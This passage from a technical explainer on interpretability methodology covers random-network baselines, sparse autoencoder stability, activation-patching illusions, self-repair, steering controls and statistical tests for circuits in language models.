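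Randomised copies also help to estimate how often a method gives a positive result when the claim is false, a rate that was assumed in the earlier Bayesian calculations. If a positive result means scoring above 0.50, all 20 copies give one, so the likelihood ratio cannot be much above 1. If it means scoring above every copy, false positives occur about once in 21 tries. A probe that beats every copy for 80% of true claims then has a ratio of about 17, but only against the explanation that the result needs no training. The copies don't show how often the row of stars would cause a false positive.

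### Saliency maps and randomised BERT

Adebayo and colleagues made this comparison for input attribution in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier, and the maps could still look plausible after the researchers randomised the classifier's weights. A map that mostly traces the outlines of objects would behave this way, since the outlines are in the picture whatever the network has learned. Some causal methods that match a network to a proposed algorithm can also find a match in a random network.

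The BERT example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* contains two different errors. The researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a randomised BERT, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated the main directions of variation in every layer with the sentiment labels. Some correlations had p below 0.05, as was bound to happen by chance with so many tests, and the researchers did not expect these to survive a correction for multiple testing. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, but no such correction would remove that result, because the probe relied on information about the words that was still present after the random layers.

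They then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Sentiment probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained network, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the randomised copies at any layer. The gap between the trained network and the randomised copies widened in later layers, so BERT may well have learned something about sentiment that this test was too weak to confirm. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

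A third experiment revisited earlier work reporting that language models represent where places are, because a linear probe can predict latitude and longitude from a model's activations on place names. In Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the embeddings (the vectors that encode the tokens before the first layer) already explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates. When the researchers kept those embeddings and randomised the layers above them, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers explained more than the randomised ones, and the difference was clear by the last layer. The model therefore seems to build up its representation of space across its layers, but much of what the probe decoded was already in the embeddings.

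### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, but this may not make it less likely to find what the researcher hoped for. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the activations of each trained model and of several randomised versions of it. As another control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with random noise, using new noise each time the token occurred.

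A language model wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each SAE, basing each explanation on the texts that activated the feature most. It then used the explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts would activate the feature. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and randomised networks, while the noise control stayed near chance. The smallest models showed a gap between trained and randomised networks. In many settings, the quality of the SAE's reconstructions also did not clearly distinguish the two.

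What did separate them was how many different tokens activated a feature. Heap and colleagues measured this by entropy,

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

where qᵢ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token i. (The base of the logarithm only sets the unit.) A feature that responds to "dreadful" alone has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words of blame has an entropy of 3. In trained networks entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In randomised networks it tended to stay low. High entropy is no guarantee of a good feature, however, since the noise control also had high entropy, and its explanations were close to worthless.

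Random networks can produce interpretable features because they preserve structure in their input. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions from a large set, x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

which is still a sum of a few directions, with WD in place of D. An SAE can find the new directions as it would have found the old ones. Toy experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may do more than preserve this structure, because passing data through a small random network made even some unstructured inputs easier to describe sparsely. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

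Heap and colleagues also raise an objection to their own test. A random network does perform a computation, though an uninteresting one, and an SAE trained on it may describe that computation correctly. This is a fair defence of SAEs, but it doesn't help a researcher who cites a well-explained feature as evidence of what a network has learned. The result also may not hold for every kind of data. Earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that words for a concept tend to be rare in text, which suits an SAE, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare on the board.

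### Which null answers which question

A null is informative only about what it removes. The main options remove quite different things:

| Null | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Did training contribute anything? | The words of the input still come through |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? | Embeddings trained for other layers may not suit random ones |
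| One block reinitialised | Does the result depend on what this block learned? | Later blocks receive input unlike any they were trained on |
| Randomly rotated activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons, or on a direction fixed in advance? | It cannot test a linear probe that is retrained after the rotation |
| Shuffled labels | Could fitting and searching alone produce the score? | A star detector passes easily |
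| Early checkpoint | Did the structure appear later in training? | The structure may already be there |

The choice of baseline can change the main result. In the film-review case, the probe would score about 0.50 with shuffled labels, and it scores 0.70 when the network is fully randomised. Suppose it scores 0.80 with random layers on top of trained embeddings. The original score of 0.85 is then 35, 15 or 5 points above the baseline, depending on which one is used. Each difference is the right answer to a different question, and only the 5-point difference can support a claim that the upper layers work out the reviewer's overall judgement.

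Shuffled labels are the weakest of these nulls. They resemble the control tasks described earlier, except that the random labels need not be tied to any word or film. They do catch the error in the salmon study, because a search through thousands of directions is as likely to find a chance match with shuffled labels as with real ones.

Rotation is easy to misuse. If R is a rotation and w is the probe's direction, then

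(Rw)·(Rh) = w·h

so a probe trained again on the rotated activations can reach exactly the same predictions as before. A researcher who found no drop in accuracy would have learned nothing about the network. The test makes sense for a claim that one particular neuron responds to praise, since a rotation mixes each neuron with all the others.

Early checkpoints are useful because they are real networks at a realistic scale, but choosing one from before the mechanism formed requires some knowledge of when it formed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite evidence that induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence) form abruptly early in training, and that syntax emerges before semantics. The p-value formula also doesn't suit checkpoints from a single training run, because they all share one starting point and one order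 of data, so twenty of them are much closer to one independent draw than to twenty.

Even when all the weights are randomised, the result depends on how the random weights are chosen. Heap and colleagues got results closer to the trained network's when they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones than when they used the same model's actual starting weights. Training changes the scale of a network's weights as well as what it has learned, so researchers who compare a trained network with its starting weights can mistake a difference in scale for an effect of learning.

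Full randomisation is usually no use for testing a steering result. A network with random weights can't judge film reviews sensibly, so the vector has no behaviour to change. A better control is to keep the trained network and add random vectors of the same length as the steering vector.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

One can also keep the language model unchanged and randomise part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), with SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. An SAE has a decoder, which holds the dictionary's directions, and an encoder, which computes how active each one is. In two versions, they fixed either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move during training, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point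 at 0.8 or more.

These results are for one type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma. The middle columns give the accuracy of probes that use the SAE's best one or five features for a concept. The last column gives scores for attempts to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe, best feature | Probe, best five | Editing facts |
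|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the random baselines "match" fully trained SAEs. No single baseline in the table does well on every measure, and the paper's summary compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline came closest on each one. In their statistical tests across models, layers and types of SAE, the trained version did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for the best single feature, and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three random seeds per comparison, the remaining cases are weak evidence that the two are equal.

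The version with nearly random directions is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

φ = 0.8r + 0.6u

where training can choose u freely at right angles to r. That leaves plenty of room to learn, and the encoder is not restricted at all. But when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which reduces the weight on u to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the best-feature score to 0.637. So the more modest conclusion stands, that a respectable score on these tests can come from a dictionary whose directions are mostly random.

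Part of the reason is the size of the dictionary. The Gemma SAEs have 73,728 features, so a search for the one that best tracks sentiment will find something that correlates with it, much as the analysis of the salmon's brain scan found seemingly active voxels. An SAE feature chosen this way, like the one in the film-review case, should have to outperform the best feature from a random dictionary of the same size.

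*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), treats the two kinds of randomisation as challenges to different sources of apparent interpretability. The frozen SAEs still take their input from a trained language model, so their success is evidence about whether the learned dictionary adds anything to that model's activations, not about what an untrained model contains.

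### What a pass or a failure leaves open

A trained network that outscores its randomised copies has learned something, but the researcher may have misidentified what. In the earlier formula, a layer stores the reviewer's judgement with strength a and the stars with strength b. Suppose a is 0 both before and after training, while training raises b from 0.26 to 0.52, with noise of standard deviation 0.5. The best probe on the original reviews then scores 70% on the untrained network and 85% on the trained one, the same as in the example above, even though the layer stores nothing about the reviewer's judgement. Ruling this out requires running both networks on reviews whose stars are independent of the text.

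Failing this test is as easy to over-interpret as passing it. Probes for parts of speech did no better on some of BERT's layers than on randomised copies, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cautions against concluding that those layers lack the information. Much of it is available in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. The trained network may also use information that was there before training. For example, a network can learn to base its output on the word "dreadful" even if the word is as easy to decode before training as after. Only an intervention would show that the network uses it.

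A failure can also occur because scores are already near their maximum. If every page has its row of stars, a probe might reach 98% on the trained network and on every randomised copy, leaving almost no room for a learned judgement to raise the score. Random layers can also perform useful computation. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), Zhong and Andreas trained only a transformer's embeddings, left the other layers random, and found surprising abilities at algorithmic tasks. A result that survives randomisation may therefore come from such computation as well as from structure in the data.

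If the probe fails the test, it no longer counts as evidence that the network learned to represent sentiment, and the claim then depends on any other evidence for it.

### Would another seed find the same features?

SAEs trained on the same network can also learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same feature in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

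By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. The overlap was smaller for larger dictionaries and grew with longer training. An older type of SAE, which penalises activity instead of keeping a fixed number of features active, was more stable. Features found by only one SAE tended to have poorer explanations, but not always. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, so a good explanation doesn't guarantee that another run would find the feature.

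A feature may be missing from one SAE only because that SAE divides up the same region differently. Suppose one SAE has three directions at right angles to each other, and another has a single direction along their diagonal. The diagonal direction has a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with each of the three, so it counts as missing from the first SAE, even though the first SAE can reproduce it exactly by adding its three directions together.

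In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by training 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. That is far more than Paulo and Belrose found, but the dictionaries were smaller, the network was different, and a match needed only similar decoder vectors. Most features reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. The unstable ones were active less often and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little harm to the SAE's reconstructions or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to compensate for the unstable ones being active less often.

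The unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same subspace, as the diagonal example would suggest. But the effective dimension of that subspace was about 60% of the whole activation space, compared with 80% for the stable features, so knowing that a feature lies inside it barely narrows down the feature's direction. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from stable features by pooling the features of several SAEs and keeping those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE.

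A researcher who finds an SAE feature for favourable reviews can test it by training nine more SAEs with different seeds and counting how many contain it. If none does, the feature should not support a claim about the network unless a small group of features in the other SAEs serves the same function. If all nine do, the match was probably not luck, but as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, recurrence does not validate a feature's meaning. A feature that responds to the row of stars may well recur too.

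## Can changing a model's activations mislead about its mechanism?

Whether a feature recurs across SAEs, or a probe beats an untrained-network baseline, depends on what the activations contain. To learn whether the network uses any of that information, a researcher has to change the activations and watch the output. Such interventions count as stronger evidence than correlations because the researcher sets the activation's value directly. In an ordinary run, the activation varies with everything else in the review, and any of that could explain why it matches the verdict. If only the activation changes, any change in the verdict must be due to it.

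Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a tiny network that illustrates both this advantage and its limits. Let c be 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let three hidden units and the output be

(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (c, 0, c)

output = 2x₂ + x₃

The output always equals c. A probe on x₁ would be perfect, but changing x₁ never affects the output, while changing x₃ flips it. Intervening on single units therefore identifies the one the network uses, which a probe could not do. Interventions along a direction that combines several units are harder to interpret correctly.

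### A patch that opens an idle route

Patching along a direction v of length 1 copies only the component along v from review A into review B:

patched h = h(B) + (v·h(A) − v·h(B)) v

Let v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, with A favourable and B unfavourable. A's activations are (1, 0, 1) and B's are (−1, 0, −1), so their components along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The patch therefore adds √2·v, which is (1, 1, 0), to B's activations and produces (0, 1, −1). The output is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, so the verdict on B flips to favourable.

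In every ordinary run x₃ carries the verdict, and here it still has its unfavourable value, yet the usual reasoning would conclude that v carries the verdict. x₁ tracks the review but has no connection to the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. They call x₂ dormant because it could affect the output but is 0 for every review. The patch takes the difference between the reviews from x₁ and puts part of it into x₂, which affects the output only when somebody intervenes. Copying x₁ and x₂ completely from A to B gives (1, 0, −1), and the output stays at −1.

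Deleting the component along v does not expose the problem. It turns (c, 0, c) into (c/2, −c/2, c), for which the output is 0, so the network can no longer classify the input. A researcher who ran both tests would conclude that v was sufficient and necessary.

The researchers looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small on a name-completion task called indirect object identification (IOI). They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. The direction was supposed to represent whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task.

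The illusion is likely to occur in an MLP. This one expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the expanded layer cannot affect anything later. The table shows the average percentage of GPT-2's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average.

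| What the researchers patched | MLP of layer 8 | Running list after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| All the activations there | −8% | 123.6% |

Without its disconnected part, the MLP direction lost most of its effect, while the direction in the running list kept nearly all of its effect. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the running list had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the heads that copy the name are most sensitive, against about 0.03 for random vectors. But no part of the running list is disconnected from everything later; Makelov and colleagues counted a part as disconnected if three of the heads that copy the name could not read it.

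Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because they tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and templates. They also found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. In the larger GPT2-XL, they found similar directions that changed which facts the model recalled. This may explain why editing a fact works at layers where causal tracing did not locate it.

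### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed DAS, and they think the MLP directions reflect how the network represents things.

In their main argument, they apply the test from the table to the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as the real route in the tiny network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1). The connected part of the direction, which lies along these weights, is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Patching the whole direction moves the output from −1 to 1, but patching the connected part alone moves it only to −0.6, 20% of the original effect, so the test rejects the right direction.

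The same arithmetic, taken further than they took it, shows that the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, so it scores better on the test than the real one. The result also depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales each part to length 1, and they expect this to make the loss larger. With that rescaling, both directions instead keep 100% of their effect, because a network with a single output has only one connected direction and the test patches along the same vector whichever candidate it started from. This is a good reason not to trust the test in the tiny network, but it doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the connected space has hundreds of dimensions and the test gave very different results for the MLP and the running list.

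They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 gets the task right about 92% of the time, so they read the result as a failure to find anything. The measure in the table can be large even when no answer changes. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, and that three with this much effect would change the answer. The objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it may have learned only to return a particular answer.

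There is little disagreement about the location itself. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching in the running list after layer 8 gave the intended answer 70% of the time, while patching in layer 8's MLP gave it 4% of the time.

Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues still disagree about what a successful patch has to show. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the tiny network are arbitrary, because rotating its hidden units can give the illusory direction the role of x₃. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the running list. They find it implausible that nearly every MLP between two communicating components represents the same feature twice in ways that cancel out. Wu and colleagues compare the pattern to a network that computes x − x + x, which copies its input in two ways, and regard both copies as real.

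The evidence favours Makelov and colleagues on how GPT-2 processes ordinary sentences, because a direction that works with random MLP weights is not evidence that the MLP learned the feature. The dispute matters much less to a researcher who only wants to control the output. As Lamsiyah and colleagues point out, a feature can be useful for control even when the explanation of its mechanism is wrong.

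### When a component that matters seems dispensable

Interventions can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and might be expected to encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such compensation across model families and sizes when individual attention heads were ablated on ordinary training text. The compensation rarely restored the whole effect, varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded what was lost.

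They identified two contributing mechanisms. First, normalisation rescales the final list of activations, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. Second, a few neurons in late layers normally cancel part of what an earlier head adds, so they cancel less when that head is removed.

Suppose unit A adds 3 to the score for a favourable verdict, and unit B subtracts half of whatever A adds, so the score is 1.5. Removing A lowers the score by only 1.5, to 0, because B's subtraction also falls to 0. B follows the same rule throughout, but because its contribution rises from −1.5 to 0, a researcher might conclude that it was compensating for the loss of A. A's direct contribution is 3 and its net effect is 1.5, so the right figure depends on which of these the claim is about.

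A true backup, unit C, would stay at 0 while A is active and add 3 when A is inactive. Removing A would then leave the output unchanged, even though the network normally depends on A. Setting A to half its usual value can distinguish B from C, because B's contribution moves halfway and C's stays at 0.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, ran this kind of experiment on four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. They first found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict, then varied the strength of those neurons' signal and measured the contribution of later units. They fitted a straight line,

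E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite class. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. In 52 of those the slope was negative, so they opposed the signal before anyone intervened, like unit B. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted two others reasonably well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

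Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like self-repair is always ablation releasing an opposition that was already there. Their evidence supports this for their task, but the general claim goes too far. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, which may favour units of one type. On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern. That result is compatible with some heads being real backups, and with the variation that Rushing and Nanda saw on ordinary text.

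Their scale also clarifies what an ablation does. If a is a neuron's normal activation on a prompt and m is the midpoint between that value and its value on a matching prompt of the opposite class, then setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so m = 4. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength. On the false statement it gives λ = 2, which doubles the signal without reversing it. If the neuron averages 5 over the whole dataset, replacing its value with that average halves the signal on the true statement and reverses it at half strength on the false one. Removing the signal would require setting the neuron to 4, which neither method does.

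### Controls for steering

Steering needs controls because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a network does. The simplest control is to add random vectors of the same length at the same layer. If many of them change film verdicts as much as the sentiment vector does, the effect depends on the vector's length. As with probes, random vectors are a weak control. A stricter one uses vectors of the same length for features that the network represents but that should be irrelevant to the verdict, such as the film's genre or the review's tense.

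Dose and sign give more information. Let f(λ) be the share of favourable verdicts after adding λw. The effect can be split into a part that depends on the sign and a part that does not:

directional part = [f(λ) − f(−λ)] / 2

other part = [f(λ) + f(−λ)] / 2 − f(0)

Suppose 50% of the verdicts are favourable without steering, 80% after adding w and 76% after subtracting it. A researcher who only added w would report a 30-point effect. Only 2 of those points depend on whether w is added or subtracted, and the other 28 suggest that steering disrupts the network in a way that happens to favour one verdict. The effect should also grow steadily with dose while activations stay within the range found on real reviews. An effect that appears only far outside that range is weak evidence about ordinary processing.

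Side effects need to be measured at the same steering strength as the intended effect. If steering towards favourable verdicts also makes the network confuse horror films with dramas, the vector has changed more than sentiment. Controls also have to match in other respects, such as the layer where the vector is applied. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling a model's output language in which a vector computed as the difference between average activations scored 84.5 and an SAE-based vector scored 42.3. Both used a strength of 5, but at different layers (20 and 25), so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone.

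SAEs create a further problem. A researcher who edits one feature often replaces the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which is imperfect, so the output may change even if the edit does nothing. Running the SAE without any edit measures this. Lamsiyah and colleagues also give a formula that avoids it:

h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the feature activities before and after the edit, and D converts them back into activations. Whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct stays in h.

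A direction for the row of stars could pass all of these controls. It would have a larger effect than random vectors and irrelevant features, reverse its effect when its sign is flipped, work at strengths the model normally produces, and leave other tasks unaffected. The controls help rule out effects caused by damaging the model or steering it too strongly, but removing a confound from the contrast that produced the vector requires a better contrast.

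### Did the intervention change what it was meant to change?

An experimenter who deletes or reverses a property in a model's representation usually assumes that the operation worked and left everything else alone. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well both assumptions held. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should agree with "boy", and tried to change BERT's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural. The change was meant to leave BERT's representation of the number of the nearby noun, "keys", intact.

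To check, they trained separate validation probes on examples in which the two nouns' numbers were independent. Completeness is how closely the probe's prediction for the subject matches the intended result. For a reversal from singular to plural it is

completeness = 1 − δ(prediction after, intended prediction)

where δ is the total variation distance, which for two options is simply the difference in probability. If the probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. For a deletion the intended prediction is 50:50, and the distance is doubled so that the scale still runs from 0 to 1. A probe that still gives "singular" 0.8 after deletion yields a completeness of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

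Selectivity is how little the probe's prediction for the other noun changes, on the same scale. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, the gap between real and control tasks, is a different quantity.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either is low. These are the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
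|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Reverses the property along linear probes | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses it by gradient steps against a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Same, with a stronger search | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Same, in repeated steps | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Deletes it along linear probes | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes it within a small subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

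No method managed both. The amnesic probing results on BERT came from INLP, which deletes repeatedly, so its low completeness is another reason to be careful with null results from deletion. But the two experiments are not directly comparable, because Elazar and colleagues kept deleting until no linear probe worked, whereas the setting here balances deletion against side effects.

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP but moves the activation to the other side of their decision boundaries instead of deleting the feature, which made it far more complete. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion does worse because it creates activations that correspond to no sentence. "Boys" is a natural counterpart to "boy", but English has no noun without a number. The validation probes were not trained on such activations and may misclassify them. The gradient methods raise a similar doubt because they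 search for changes that shift a probe's prediction, and a change that produces a false reading in one probe may partly do so in another.

The ranking also depends on the layer, with the gradient methods most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in the last three. A method validated at one layer may therefore not be suitable at another. At most settings, AlterRep reduced BERT's accuracy on the verbs from about 99% to nearly zero. This is strong evidence that something AlterRep changed matters, but its selectivity of 0.72 means the change also affected the nearby noun.

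*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M. Its method reached perfect completeness and was more reliable than competing methods on all but one set of sentences. Better interventions are therefore possible, but checking them still depends on a probe.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A circuit makes a larger claim than a direction does, since it names the components that perform a task and implies that the rest are unnecessary. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned this into three strict tests:

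- Equivalence. The circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other on a random input.
- Independence. After the circuit is removed, the remainder's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality. Removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless connection matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove connections from those.

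They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing repeated text (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing the documentation of a function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
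| Choosing a year later than a given one | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The discovered circuits still have value despite these failures. Shi and colleagues found them far better than random subnetworks, and removing 20% of the connections from two of the circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because each test starts by assuming that the circuit has the ideal property and fails it only if the data contradict this. With few inputs, even a poor circuit may pass. If a circuit outscores the model on only 30% of inputs, 20 inputs would often be too few to detect the difference, while 500 would almost certainly be enough. The equivalence test also measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit that always scored slightly below the model would fail, while one that was much better on half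 the inputs and much worse on the other half would pass.

Every such score depends on how the researcher treats the components outside the circuit. The researcher can set them to zero, to their average values, or to their values on a modified input. For example, Shi and colleagues describe taking a prompt about a war that began in 1973 and changing the year to 1901, which keeps the sentence intact but removes the need for a year after 73.

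Suppose the full model prefers the right answer by 5 points, of which the circuit contributes 2 and the other components contribute a constant 3 on every prompt. If the other components are set to zero, the circuit recovers 2/5, or 40%, of the preference. If they are replaced with their averages, it recovers 100%, since the constant 3 remains. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much of the preference the circuit produces unaided, while the second measures how much of the variation between prompts it explains. Miller and colleagues (2024) found that the faithfulness scores of published circuits are sensitive to such choices, as the drop in the IOI circuit's score from 87% to below 50% also suggests. A faithfulness score should therefore always be reported with the kind of ablation used.

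### Many circuits, one network

Several incompatible explanations can pass the same test even in a very small network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied networks small enough to search thoroughly, and many different circuits and algorithms passed. An invented network with four hidden units shows how. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its hidden units are

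p = 1 if only the first input is 1

q = 1 if only the second input is 1

r = 1 if at least one input is 1

s = 1 if both inputs are 1

and it outputs 1 whenever p + q + r − s is above 0.5.

There are 16 ways to choose which units to keep while setting the rest to zero. Six of them give the right output for all four inputs: {p, q}, {p, q, s}, {r, s}, {p, r, s}, {q, r, s} and the full set. Choosing the smallest circuits leaves {p, q} and {r, s}, which share no units and describe different algorithms. One checks each acceptable case separately, and the other checks for "at least one" and rules out "both".

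Each of these two circuits also has two interpretations. No input gives r = 0 and s = 1, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish "r and not s" from "r or s but not both". Similarly, p and q are never both 1, so ordinary runs cannot distinguish "p or q" from "exactly one of p and q". This makes four explanations in total, all of them perfect on every input.

The network still answers correctly after either pair is removed, so each looks dispensable. Shi and colleagues' independence test would not detect this if the score is the output's distance from the threshold. After {r, s} is removed, that distance is 0.5 on every input, and a constant is independent of any variable. The circuit {r, s} would therefore pass the test, even though removing it causes no errors.

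Interventions that force unusual values can distinguish between the explanations. With both inputs 0, setting p to 1 changes the full network's output to 1, which an explanation containing only r and s cannot predict. Likewise, an explanation containing only p and q cannot predict the effect of setting r to 1. If the researcher keeps only r and s, and sets r to 0 and s to 1, the output is 0, which supports the interpretation "r and not s". But no input produces that combination, so someone interested only in ordinary inputs could reasonably say that the difference between the two interpretations doesn't matter.

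### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Researchers can start with an algorithm, rather than with components, and look for it in the network. For indirect object identification (IOI), the algorithm might first determine whether the repeated name came first and then return the other name. An alignment map specifies which part of the activations corresponds to each variable in the algorithm. The researcher swaps that part between two inputs, makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match. Distributed alignment search (DAS) usually restricts the map to a rotation, so each variable must occupy a linear subspace.

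Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that sufficiently flexible maps can fit an algorithm even to a random network. For example, suppose that a random layer gives each of four reviews a different activation, and that the map turns the activation for review i into a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ), with all eight values different. The researcher treats the first value as the algorithm's variable. Replacing review i's first value with review j's gives (aⱼ, bᵢ), a pair that no review produces. The map has to convert each of the twelve such pairs back into an activation, but nothing restricts which one. It can therefore send every pair to an activation from which the later layers happen to produce the output that the algorithm requires. The map then gets a perfect score, although the network has learned nothing.

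The construction needs three conditions. Different inputs must produce different activations at the chosen layer, or the map can't treat them differently. The later layers must be able to produce every required output from some activation, with enough of these activations for each input to have its own. And the map must be reversible but otherwise unrestricted, including being nonlinear, because a rotation can't assign the twelve pairs so freely.

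Restricting the map to rotations is therefore a substantial assumption. It makes the score more informative, but a network that stores a variable along a curve would fail the test. A researcher who allows a more flexible map needs to compare its accuracy with that of an equally flexible map fitted to a randomised network, on inputs that neither map saw in training. Wu and colleagues ask for the same separation of training and test examples in DAS. Success on new inputs makes it less likely that the map memorised pairings, but the map may still compute the variable itself, as a powerful probe can.

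### Interventions that separate the rivals

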